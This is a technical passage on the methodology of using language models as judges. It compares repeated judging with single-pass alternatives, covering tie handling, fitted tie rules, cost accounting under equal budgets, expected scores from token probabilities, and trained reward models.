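The fitted rule was more accurate than the majority vote in every comparison. As the number of calls rose from 4 to 12, the fitted rule improved on every task, while the majority vote got worse on all six RewardBench 2 categories. Two other judges, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B, showed the same pattern on those categories.

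### Why voting can stall when the judge may declare a tie

When a judge's most frequent verdict on a pair is wrong, adding more votes makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong, and a tie option creates many such cases. If two answers are equally good but the judge picks A in 60% of calls and a tie in the other 40%, a single call is right 40% of the time and a 25-call majority vote 15%. This happened often on the Factuality pairs, where the majority verdict was a tie in only about 6% of cases although 53.3% of the labels were ties.

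Many of those labels are debatable. In most RewardBench 2 categories, each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, which form six pairs. Three pairs include the right answer, and the other three contain two wrong answers, which the study labels as ties. The study therefore counts a judge as mistaken for preferring one wrong answer to another, even when that answer is less wrong.

The prompt also affects how often a judge declares a tie. On 336 pairs of translations that human raters considered equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie in 12.4%, 21.3% or 37.6% of its verdicts, depending on which of three similar prompts it received.

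Allowing ties removed most of Gemini's position bias on these pairs. When it had to choose a winner, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could declare a tie, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times.

### How much of the gain comes from the tie rate

The fitted rule uses labels to estimate how common ties are, while most of the methods it is compared with use no labels. Because β is always positive, the rule makes A more probable than B exactly when A has more votes. It can therefore turn a preference into a tie or a tie into a preference, but it can never turn a majority for A into a verdict for B, so its whole advantage over majority voting comes from when it calls a tie.

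Counts for the Factuality pairs, averaged over 20 splits, show how large this effect is.

| Factuality pairs | Majority vote | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ties recognized (of about 496) | 39 | 371 |
| Winners correctly named (of about 441) | 359 | 149 |
| Wrong winner named | 66 | 14 |

The fitted rule gained 332 ties and lost 210 correct winners. It was more reliable when it named a winner, but it found only a third of the actual winners, compared with four fifths for the majority vote. This would be a poor trade-off in best-of-N selection, where the evaluator must pick an answer. Breaking the fitted rule's ties in favor of the answer with more votes would produce the same choices as counting the votes for A and B and ignoring the tie votes.

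On Chinese-to-English translation, the fitted rule made the opposite correction and reduced the number of ties. The prompt told the judge to treat a tie as the default, and the majority vote declared one in about 49% of cases, although only 18% of the labels were ties. The fitted rule correctly identified 156 more winners but 56 fewer ties. Because it can correct for either too many or too few ties, depending on the task, it is useful whenever ties count in the final score.

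The simplest control is a constant answer. Always answering "tie" on Factuality scores 53.3% without a judge, while the fitted rule scored 53.6% with four calls. The rule is built to minimize average error, but on that measure it did worse than the constant answer with four calls (0.487 against 0.467) and slightly better with 12 (0.451). On the other five RewardBench 2 categories, the fitted rule with 12 calls beat the constant answer by 10 to 23 points, so the votes there helped distinguish tied pairs from decided ones.

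A stronger control would use the same labels to fit a single number for the majority vote. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) does this for automatic measures of translation quality with a procedure called tie calibration. It treats two translations as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold, and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on labeled pairs. In the paper's English-to-German results, a measure that always predicts a tie scored 53.4%, while the best real measure scored 60.5%.

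For repeated judging, the threshold would apply to the lead in votes. The evaluator would call a tie unless one answer led by more than, say, a third of the K votes, and would tune that fraction on the same 50 labeled pairs. If this matched the fitted rule, the gain would come from learning the threshold, and the Davidson model would add nothing. If the fitted rule still did better, the difference would measure the value of using the margin and the tie votes together. Dadkhahi and colleagues did not run this control. The only rival method that used the labels received them as examples in its prompt and made only two calls. How much of the 14-point gain on Factuality a simple threshold would recover is unknown, but the small number of labels needed for fitting suggests that it could be a lot. Average error improved little after about 100 labeled pairs, and on the two tasks they highlight,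 20 were enough to clearly beat the majority vote.

*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the scores of different judges, reports separately how much accuracy comes from correcting the individual judges' scores and how much from the way it combines them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, suggests that training on labeled preferences can help more than taking a majority vote. With ties allowed, a majority vote of eight different models scored 47.9% and 50.4% in two conditions, almost the same as the best single model in each. A small model trained on labeled preferences scored 50.5% and 55.8%.

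The same question applies to the Google study's comparison with people. On Chinese-to-English translation, Dadkhahi and colleagues checked each of eight human raters against the majority of the others. With two calls per pair, the fitted judge agreed with that majority more often than four of the raters did. With 12 calls, it agreed more often than seven of them. But the rule had learned from labeled examples how readily the group calls a tie, while each human rater had only a personal standard.

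A fitted tie rule also needs labels from the kind of data it will be used on. Deutsch and colleagues found that a threshold tuned on one year's Chinese-to-English data worked poorly on the next year's, probably because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%. The parameters in the Google study usually transferred well between RewardBench 2 categories but poorly between those categories and translation. Factuality was an exception, because its parameters worked badly on most other categories even though its share of tied labels was close to theirs. The judge's tendency to declare ties on a task must therefore matter too.

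## Counting cost and setting equal budgets

The cost of asking a judge eight times depends on the unit of cost and on how the provider bills for the prompt. It can be barely more than the cost of asking once, less than four times as much, or eight times as much.

Suppose the instructions, the question and one candidate answer take up 2,000 tokens, and the judge writes 200 tokens in reply. Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices the prompt costs $0.005 and the reply $0.003, so one judgment costs $0.008. Eight separate calls cost $0.064. If the provider charges for the prompt once and returns eight replies to it, the cost is 0.005 + 8 × 0.003 = $0.029. K = 8 can therefore cost either 8 times or about 3.6 times as much as a single judgment.

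With a shared prompt, the relative price of K judgments is

1 + (K − 1) × f

where f is the share of a single judgment's price that pays for output. In the example f is 37.5%. It rises when the prompt is short or the judge writes at length, which is why Lail and Markham's eight replies cost five times as much as one.

### Five units of cost

| Unit | What it hides | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
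| Calls | Length of prompt and reply, size of model | Staying within a provider's request limit |
| Tokens | Size of model, difference between reading and writing | Comparing methods that use the same model |
| Operations | Memory traffic and idle hardware | Comparing methods across model sizes |
| Price | Discounts, profit margins and later price changes | Choosing what to buy now |
| Waiting time | How many machines ran at once and how busy they were | Live monitoring, or any use where someone waits |

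Token counts are easy to record and don't go out of date. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares a multi-stage checker with a repeated judge, which rejects a solution when the share of "reject" votes reaches a chosen threshold. Both methods use the same total of input and output tokens, counting every stage. Matching tokens works here because both methods use the same model. It would favor a 32-billion-parameter judge over a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, because each of the judge's tokens takes about 20 times as much computing.

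Price can be used to compare models of different sizes, and for closed models it may be the only measure of cost available. Lail and Markham use it as a proxy for compute because the providers publish neither parameter counts nor compute estimates. But prices change for reasons unrelated to the judge. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 by 20% for input, to $4, and by 33% for output, to $20. For the example judgment, that lowered the price of eight replies to a shared prompt from 3.6 to 3.3 times the price of one reply.

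Price also depends on speed. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, with 40% off for background requests that can take up to eight hours. The fastest service costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. The example judgment would cost $0.014 at the slow rate, $0.024 at the standard rate and $0.072 at the fastest. Budgets are not equal if the repeated judge runs at the discounted rate and the single call at the standard rate, unless the single call must be fast and the repeated judge can wait.

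### Counting operations

A transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all language models, is a stack of L layers. It represents each token as a list of d numbers. In each layer, large tables of fixed weights transform this list, temporarily widening it to m numbers, and a step called attention combines it with information from earlier tokens. An output layer then computes a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary.

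Montgomery and colleagues count the additions and multiplications in each part. In the table, P is the number of prompt tokens and W is the number of written tokens. The worked figures use the example's 2,000-token prompt and 200-token reply, and the dimensions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (L = 64, d = 5,120, m = 27,648, V = 152,064).

| Part | Operations | Reading the prompt | Writing the reply |
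|---|---|---|---|
| Layer projections (the weight tables) | L(8d² + 4dm) per token | 99.3 trillion | 9.9 trillion |
| Attention over the prompt | 4dL × P(P + 1)/2 | 2.6 trillion | – |
| Attention while writing | 4dL × [PW + W(W − 1)/2] | – | 0.6 trillion |
| Output layer | 2dV per written token | – | 0.3 trillion |
| Total | | 101.9 trillion | 10.8 trillion |

Montgomery and colleagues set both V and W to 1 for a discriminative verifier, which outputs one number. Nearly all of its compute then goes to processing the input.

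The formula is approximate because the term 4dm assumes two large weight matrices per layer, while Qwen has three, and 8d² assumes larger attention matrices than Qwen's. Correcting both raises the operation count for the projections by about a quarter. A common shortcut, two operations per parameter per token, comes close to the corrected figure. The shortcut fails for long prompts because the number of operations for attention over the prompt grows with the square of its length. With these dimensions, attention requires more operations than the projections beyond about 76,000 tokens. A judge might read a prompt that long when evaluating the full record of an AI agent's work.

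Processing an input token takes about 51 billion operations here, and generating an output token takes about 54 billion. Eight replies to a shared prompt take 1.7 times as many operations as one reply but cost 3.6 times as much.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens in the example, although they need about the same number of operations. This is probably largely because they take longer to process. The model has the whole prompt from the start, so the processor can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to all 2,000 tokens. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the processor must fetch all the weights again for every token. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time while the weights load.

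A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision. An Nvidia H100 processor can fetch about 3.35 terabytes per second and perform just under 1,000 trillion operations per second. Reading the prompt takes at least 0.1 seconds, or 0.05 milliseconds per token. Writing the reply takes at least 3.8 seconds, or 19 milliseconds per token. Reading takes under 3% of the total time, even though it accounts for 90% of the operations.

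Measuring waiting time favors repetition, because the processor can write several replies at once and use each weight it fetches for all of them. On one H100, Montgomery and colleagues needed an average of 273 seconds to generate one solution to a competition mathematics problem, 288 seconds to generate four together and 448 seconds to generate eight. Beyond eight, each doubling of the number of solutions nearly doubled the time, so parallel writing added little time only up to about four. Measuring waiting time favors discriminative verifiers even more, since they write nothing, and their advantage over written checking was much larger in waiting time than in operations.

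An evaluator who sends a provider eight requests at once also has to wait for the slowest to finish. If one call in 20 takes longer than ten seconds, and the delays are independent, about a third of eight-call judgments will take longer than ten seconds.

### Which interfaces share the prompt

OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, has a setting called n that requests up to 128 replies to one prompt. OpenAI says it charges for the tokens generated across all the replies. The documentation is less explicit about whether the prompt is charged once or for every reply, but according to an answer on the company's developer forum, under *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?*, users pay only for the extra output. An evaluator can check by sending the same prompt with n = 1 and n = 8 and comparing the prompt tokens in the two usage records.

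The newer Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for all new projects, has no n setting, so K verdicts need K separate requests. Chat Completions still works with recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, but that model can use tools only through Responses. A GPT-6 Astra judge that searches the web or runs code therefore can't use n.

Lail and Markham's cost ratios for Claude also imply that the prompt is billed only once, so anyone who has to send eight separate requests would pay more than those ratios suggest.

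Prompt caching can recover much of the discount. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. On models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for at least 30 minutes and a tenth or a twentieth of the input price to reuse it. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the input price to reuse it, and Google takes 90% off for stored text on recent Gemini models. The model still generates a new reply to each request, so the verdicts remain separate samples.

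GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and takes a twentieth of the input price for reuse. For the same judgment as before:

| GPT-6.1 Sol | Cost | Relative to one uncached call |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no caching | $0.0060 | 1.0 |
| One call that stores its prompt | $0.0070 | 1.2 |
| Eight separate calls, no caching | $0.0480 | 8.0 |
| Eight calls, one stores and seven reuse | $0.0224 | 3.7 |
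| Eight calls, all of which store | $0.0560 | 9.3 |
| One request for eight replies, no caching | $0.0200 | 3.3 |

Eight calls can cost more with caching than without it if the evaluator sends them simultaneously, because the later ones may arrive before the first has stored anything. Sending one call first and the other seven after it finishes makes reuse more likely, though OpenAI does not guarantee it. Prompts under 1,024 tokens do not qualify for caching. RewardBench 2 prompts would often be too short, since the examples average about 576 tokens.

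Single-pass scoring also needs the right cache settings. OpenAI's automatic mode stores the whole prompt, so scoring each answer once incurs a surcharge for text that is never reused. Storing only the part of the prompt that all the answers share avoids this. OpenAI's guide describes a judge that stores only the scoring instructions and examples at the start of its prompt; about 70% of its input tokens came from the cache.

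The cost ratio also depends on whether the single call gets this discount. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are shared instructions already in the cache, one GPT-6.1 Sol judgment costs $0.0032, and eight judgments that also reuse the answer cost $0.0188, about six times as much. If the single call were uncached, the ratio would be about three.

Measures against bias reduce these savings. Swapping the order of two answers changes the prompt, so eight verdicts split between both orders need two prompts. At the GPT-5.4 prices, they cost $0.034 with n, versus $0.029 for one order. Rewording the instructions for every call removes the shared prompt. The extra cost may well be worthwhile, because repeating an identical prompt cannot correct position bias.

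### Calls for N candidates

Pointwise judging of N candidates, with K calls per candidate, takes NK calls. Comparing every pair, with K calls per pair, takes N(N − 1)K/2 calls, or twice that if the judge makes K calls in each order.

| Candidates, with K = 8 | Pointwise | Every pair, one order | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 48 | 96 |
| 16 | 128 | 960 | 1,920 |

Papers differ in how they define K. The 12 samples per pair in the Google study of fitted tie rules include both answer orders, so doubling them would overcount the calls. Pairwise prompts are also longer because each contains two answers. A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 comparisons, or 120 calls for 16 candidates at K = 8, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. A judge that reads all the candidates together needs only K calls, but each prompt is much longer.

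Whether to count the cost of generating the candidates depends on the question. Montgomery and colleagues include it, so a generative verifier that checks each of N solutions K times requires N(1 + K) long outputs per problem. This is right for someone deciding how to divide a budget between generating answers and checking them. If both evaluators judge the same existing answers, including the generation cost lowers the ratio between their totals but does not change the difference. Judging four answers costs $0.032 with one call each and $0.256 with eight separate calls each. If generating them cost $0.10, the totals are $0.132 and $0.356, so the ratio falls from 8 to 2.7, although repetition still adds $0.224.

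### Costs that comparisons often omit

Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and providers bill it as output. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens, and so the total cost. Users cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. If the GPT-5.4 example included 1,000 hidden tokens, one judgment would cost $0.023 instead of $0.008. Eight replies to a shared prompt would then cost 6.5 times as much as one, because the discount applies only to the prompt.

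Retries add less to the cost, unless the software repeats a whole request to replace one unreadable reply. Lail and Markham made up to three attempts whenever a reply did not end in a whole number from 1 to 10. If 2% of replies are unreadable, replacing only those raises the cost by about 2%. But about 15% of eight-reply requests would contain at least one unreadable reply, and repeating the whole request each time would raise the cost by nearly 18%.

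A model that merges the verdicts has to read them. With eight replies of 200 tokens added to the original prompt, the merging call reads 3,600 tokens, writes perhaps 200 and costs $0.012. The same money would buy four more replies to the shared prompt, so a fair test compares merging eight verdicts with a plain vote of 12.

Training costs fall mostly on single-pass scoring. To train their discriminative verifier, Montgomery and colleagues collected solutions from ten models to each of 32,000 problems, but their equal-budget curves count only the cost of use. Leaving out training is reasonable for a scorer that will judge millions of answers. For example, if training cost $2,900 and running the scorer cost almost nothing, the scorer would have to replace 100,000 eight-reply judgments at $0.029 each to recover its training cost.

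Labels have a similar one-off cost. Fifty labeled pairs for fitting a tie rule, at an assumed $2 each, cost as much as 12,500 single judgments. That cost matters little for a permanent monitoring system but could exceed the whole budget of a one-time test. Running a pilot to choose K and tuning a prompt also require labels. Evaluators should either charge these costs to the method that needs the labels or give the other method the same labels.

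### Matching on budget, accuracy or the whole curve

The most direct design is to set a spending limit per answer and allow each method as many samples as the limit covers. A limit of $0.03 covers three separate GPT-5.4 calls or eight replies to a shared prompt. Methods should be free to spend less than the limit. In the earlier half-and-half voting example, accuracy peaked at three votes, so requiring nine would make repetition look worse than it is.

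Since K must be a whole number, the budgets often don't match exactly. If the repeated judge costs $0.008 per call and is compared with one $0.015 call to a stronger model, the equal budget covers 1.875 separate calls. Rounding down to one call removes the repetition and leaves almost half the money unspent, while rounding up to two overspends by 7%. An evaluator can meet the budget exactly on average by judging a random 87.5% of the answers twice and the rest once, or can choose a budget that suits both methods.

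A larger problem is that the result holds only near the chosen budget. With Montgomery and colleagues' verifiers, the better method changed at a certain budget. A study at half that budget and another at twice that budget would have recommended opposite methods, even though both tests were fair.

Comparing costs at a fixed accuracy suits someone who has to meet a standard as cheaply as possible. Montgomery and colleagues cite Singhi and colleagues' earlier finding that generative verification needed up to eight times as much compute as a majority vote over the answers to reach the same accuracy. This design has a weakness, because a small change in the target can change the cost greatly. For the hypothetical judge with a bias variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, reaching an error variance of 0.55 takes 20 calls, reaching 0.52 takes 50, and no number of calls reaches 0.49. Accuracy measured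 on a few hundred items is too imprecise to tell such targets apart, so a claim like "four times cheaper at equal accuracy" needs an uncertainty range for the factor of four.

Plotting accuracy against cost for many settings of each method avoids the need to choose a single budget or target. The plot shows where the methods' curves cross and where extra spending stops helping, and readers can use it whatever their budget. This is the best of the three designs for most published comparisons, but it costs the most to run.

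A curve can mislead when it holds fixed a setting that a sensible user would change. With one written check per solution, the generative verifier stayed behind the discriminative one at every number of solutions up to 128, but with two checks it eventually overtook the discriminative verifier. A fair curve uses the best setting at each budget, but if that setting is chosen on the test items, it may look best partly by luck. Lail and Markham tuned a blend of scores from a small and a large model that reached 83.2% on the data used for tuning. On held-out questions it scored 80.2%, below the 81.5% that the large model reached with a plain average of eight replies. The points on a curve may also be far apart. Montgomery and colleagues doubled the number of solutions at each step, so the point where their curves cross is less certain than the published figure of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations suggests.

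Waiting-time curves also depend on how fully each method uses the hardware. If a scorer handles one answer at a time while a judge writes eight verdicts together, much of the hardware sits idle while the scorer is being timed. For bulk evaluation, the evaluator should run both methods at the largest workload the hardware runs efficiently and report processor-seconds per answer. For live use, it makes more sense to time both under the expected traffic and report the slow cases as well as the average, since a repeated judge must wait for its slowest call.

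## Choosing the single-pass rival

Even at an equal budget, repeated judging can look better than it is if the evaluator compares it with a poor single-pass method. Evaluators usually compare it with the weakest one, a single greedy verdict, which they get by setting the temperature to zero and keeping the judge's most probable score. Repeated judging can easily outperform that verdict and still do worse than an expected score from the same call, a stronger model, one longer chain of reasoning or a trained reward model.

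### Averaging over the score probabilities

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5, replies with only a number and assigns these probabilities:

| Answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Y | 10% | 35% | 50% | 5% | 4 | 3.5 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, and repeating it gives the same tie. Sampling one score for each answer puts X ahead 61.5% of the time and Y ahead 8%, with ties the other 30.5%. Comparing expected scores puts X ahead by 0.8 points in a single pass. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes the general problem that taking the most likely score turns different distributions into the same number and loses the judge's uncertainty.

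To compute the expected score, the evaluator requests the token probabilities at the position of the score and calculates

expected score = Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of the token for score s. The division corrects for any probability that went to tokens other than scores. Scores above 9 need care, because some models write "17" as two tokens, and the probability of "1" then covers both a score of 1 and the start of a longer number. Using letters as scores avoids this.

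The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and describe a sampled verdict as a version of that number degraded to one bit. A judge that gives "yes" a 55% probability for one answer and 95% for another would most likely output "yes" for both.

A judge that replies with only a number is also cheap. At the GPT-5.4 prices used earlier, a 2,000-token prompt with a one-token reply costs about $0.005, while eight written judgments that share the prompt cost $0.029. If the interface returns token probabilities, the difference could pay for asking the same question in other wordings or with the answers in the other order, which also corrects some bias.

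### How much the average gains

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Their study also shows why, since the most likely score produced more ties than any other method they tested and had the lowest accuracy.

The mean score's advantage over the most likely score shrank when the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring, because such reasoning often narrows the probability distribution so much that the two scores are almost the same. When Wang, Zhang and Choi removed the reasoning, pointwise accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 6.5 points for the mean and 1.4 points for the most likely score.

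*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), however, found that judges usually became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. On the paper's harder comparisons, many weaker models got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. An evaluator should therefore try the expected score both with and without written reasoning.

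In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared expected scores with ordinary whole-number ratings on ten sets of answer pairs. They broke the ratings' ties at random, which is fairer than counting them as errors. Expected scores generally matched or beat the ratings, with gains of up to 5 points in average accuracy. Much of the larger advantage in some other studies may come from counting ties as errors.

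There were exceptions. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, failed completely because it didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number. Qwen3 14B's score probabilities were poorly calibrated, and a probe trained on the model's internal activations worked better. The probability of "yes" worked well for choosing between two answers but correlated less well with human or GPT-4 ratings, because most of its values were close to 0 or 1.

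Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that averaging over the probabilities usually beat taking a single score, but no range of scores was reliably best across judges and datasets. An evaluator who tries several ranges should choose one on pilot data and give the repeated judge the same choice.

### One continuous score against sixteen discrete ones

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They sampled 200 attempts from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out long tasks on a computer's command line. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and it scored both on a 20-level scale. A verdict counted as right only if the successful attempt scored strictly higher.

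| Terminal-Bench pairs | 1 evaluation | 16 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with expected scores | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Tie rate with expected scores | 0% | 0% |
| Tie rate with discrete scores | 26.7% | 5.5% |

Kwok and colleagues report that one evaluation with expected scores matched the average of sixteen evaluations with discrete scores. On that evidence, an evaluator could replace sixteen calls with one by using the probabilities the model assigns to each score.

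But the result depends on how ties are scored. Tossing a coin between two tied attempts picks the right one half the time. If the sixteen discrete scores reached about 74.7% with 5.5% ties, half credit for ties would raise them to about 77.4%, nearly three points ahead of the single continuous evaluation and level with sixteen continuous ones. Differences of two or three points are also uncertain with only 200 attempts.

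Another of the study's results suggests that ties account for most of the gain. Cutting the number of score tokens from 20 to one lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 73.1% but barely affected how well the scores separated successful from failed attempts. The average score gap between them, divided by its standard deviation, was 0.799 with 20 tokens and 0.775 with one. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, these ratios would correspond to accuracies of 78.8% and 78.1%, so better separation would explain less than one point of the 4.4-point gain.

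Kwok and colleagues also examine one pair in detail. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The other gave up on the original and tested against a modified copy of the database, and its solution failed the benchmark's hidden test. Gemini usually noticed the flaw in the second attempt but described it in mild terms, such as calling the first attempt "slightly cleaner". They judged the pair 100 times:

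| Score used | Right | Tie | Wrong | Right with half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

The fairest comparison uses the same five-point scale for both methods and gives half credit for ties. The result is 69 for the expected score and 56 for the discrete one. Using a 20-level scale raises the expected score's result to 77, but the extra 8 points could be chance in 100 runs. Counting only strict wins widens the gap between the 20-level expected score and the discrete score from 77 against 56 to 77 against 12.

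The discrete score also has an advantage here, because it never ranked the failed attempt first. An evaluator who used it and sent ties to a human reviewer would have sent 88 cases and made no errors on the other 12, while the expected score produced 23 errors, none of them flagged. Expected scores almost never tie exactly, so to flag close cases the evaluator would need to set a minimum gap and treat any smaller difference as a tie.

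Repetition would work well for the discrete judge on this pair. Both scores come from the same call, so a tied call adds nothing to the gap between the averages, and one winning call is enough to put the right attempt ahead. If each call independently has a 12% chance of a win and an 88% chance of a tie, and a final tie counts as half correct, the accuracy of K calls is 1 − 0.88^K / 2. That gives 76.8% for six calls and 79.6% for seven, so the accuracy of one continuous evaluation falls between that of six and seven discrete ones. This ratio applies only to this pair, which the study presents as an illustration. On a pair where the discrete judge's rare decisions were wrong, more calls would lower its accuracy.

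For each continuous evaluation in this study, the prompt instructs Gemini to analyze both attempts carefully before scoring them, so an evaluation costs about as much as an ordinary judge call. The analysis varies between runs, which explains why the expected score also varied and why averaging sixteen expected scores still gained 2.8 points. Reading the score probabilities removes the randomness of sampling the final score, while additional runs average over different analyses.

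A judge can also use extra calls to answer different questions. Kwok and colleagues asked separately about meeting the task's requirements, the format of the output and signs of errors. Each question alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%. A comparison of repeated and single judging should therefore include a version that uses the extra calls for separate criteria.

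### A stronger model or a trained reward model, once

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also judged Terminal-Bench pairs with whole-number scores. One call was right on 74.9% of pairs and tied on 10.9%. Counting each tie as half right gives 80.4%, about three points better than sixteen evaluations by Gemini 2.5 Flash with continuous scores. By that measure, GPT-5.5 was the better choice if one of its calls cost less than sixteen of Gemini's.

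*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) allows a comparison at nearly equal compute. It trained judges with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to reason before choosing the better of two answers, without allowing ties. It tested them on RewardBench pairs and on picking the best of 32 answers, through a knockout tournament, to science, mathematics and general knowledge questions.

| Evaluator | RewardBench pairs | Best of 32 answers |
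|---|---|---|
| 7B judge, one call per comparison | 82.2% | 66.8% |
| 7B judge, majority vote | 84.8% (16 votes) | 68.2% (5 votes) |
| 32B judge, one call per comparison | 91.2% | 77.4% |
| 32B judge, majority vote | 91.9% (16 votes) | 79.7% (5 votes) |
| Skywork reward model (27B), one pass | 94.3% | 55.8% |

A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 4.5 times as many operations per token as a 7-billion-parameter one. If both generate about the same number of tokens, one call to the large judge takes slightly less compute than five calls to the small one. In the best-of-32 test, the single large call was 9.2 points more accurate. On RewardBench, it beat sixteen small calls by 6.4 points with less than a third of the compute.

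Lail and Markham found the opposite: eight GPT-5.4 mini calls beat a single GPT-5.4 call at nearly equal cost. One likely reason is that ties counted against their single call, while the judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* could not declare ties. The gap between the two models also matters, and the evaluator can measure it only on the task being judged.

The last row of the table shows why a reward model needs the same check. On RewardBench, Skywork's model, which outputs one number without writing anything, beat even the 32B judge with sixteen votes. In the best-of-32 test, it fell more than 20 points behind a judge called once per comparison. The judges' training may partly explain this, since about 180,000 of their 420,000 training pairs came from questions with checkable answers, like those in the best-of-32 test. Relying on only one of these tests would have led to dismissing either repeated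 judging (with RewardBench) or the reward model (with best-of-32).

Kwok and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 35B compare 500 pairs of videos of robots at work. With eight evaluations per pair, they report 87.4% accuracy, against 81.4% for RoboReward-8B, a reward model trained for the purpose. With one evaluation per pair, Qwen reached 81.5%, which is within the margin of error of RoboReward-8B's score. The six-point lead therefore comes entirely from repetition, and RoboReward-8B was given no comparable extra compute.

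### Longer reasoning or more samples

An evaluator can also spend the money on one longer chain of reasoning. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the judge was already doing any reasoning.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and counted the computing operations. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points for less than twice the compute. The non-reasoning judges generally still did worse than the reasoning ones when other methods were used to improve them, including combining several verdicts. Adding worked examples to the prompt took more than eight times the compute for a modest gain. For these models, one verdict with reasoning was a better use of compute than several without it.

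The benefit of reasoning before giving a verdict varies with the kind of question. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares judges that reason first with judges trained on the same data to give a verdict immediately. For the 32B model, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs from 90.9% to 98.3%, but lowered it on difficult chat pairs from 85.1% to 81.1%. Over all four categories, the gain was 0.8 points. Voting over sixteen reasoned verdicts instead of using one added 0.3 points on mathematics and code and 0.3 on difficult chat. The immediate verdict was therefore still more accurate on difficult chat, and it took less compute.

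Telling a judge that already reasons to reason more has had small and uneven effects. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had several models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, classify answers as accurate or not. They scored 96.5% at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the ambiguous items, which had the most room for improvement, they scored 64.2% at the default effort and 64.5% at low effort. Halving the reasoning and taking two verdicts might therefore reduce accuracy per verdict only slightly on such a task, though more votes often would not correct errors on ambiguous items either.

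*AJ-Bench* (2026) tested judges that can use tools to check an agent's work. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini generally did better at medium than at low reasoning effort, but high effort was not consistently better than medium. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning than without it. The paper's explanation is that reasoning well is a different skill from calling tools and interpreting their output.

Studies of problem solving have matched the token use of repeated sampling and longer reasoning more closely than studies of judging have, but their results appear to disagree. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 on long sequences of simple steps. Voting across repeated runs without reasoning helped little, while a single chain of reasoning that used as many tokens helped a lot. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave reasoning models a budget of 16,000 tokens for mathematics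 problems. Several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain extended by repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more.

The results probably disagree because the two experiments compared voting with different kinds of reasoning. The Gemma experiment used reasoning at its natural length, while the mathematics experiment forced the model to continue past where it would have stopped. Together, the results suggest letting the judge finish one normal chain of reasoning before sampling a second. This is easy to test for a particular judge in a pilot that compares one high-effort call with as many low-effort calls as the same number of tokens allows.

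### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many interfaces do not return the token probabilities needed to compute an expected score. Kwok and colleagues name GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as models that return only text. Other interfaces return probabilities for a limited list of tokens, such as the 20 most probable in a commercial interface that Gulati and Wunder examined. A limited list is usually enough for a five- or ten-point scale, because any missing score is less probable than every token on the list. It can fail when different spellings of the same score fill several places on the list, so the evaluator should add up the variants' probabilities and check how much of the total probability the recognized scores cover.

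If the interface returns only text, repeated sampling can estimate the expected score, which is how Lail and Markham justify averaging eight replies. For answers X and Y in the first table, the difference between two eight-sample averages has a standard error of 0.35 points, small enough to detect the true gap of 0.8 most of the time. The judge should run at a temperature above zero, since greedy decoding would give both answers a 4 every time. A study using a model that returns only text can show that repetition is worthwhile for that model, but the result may not carry over to a model whose probabilities are available.

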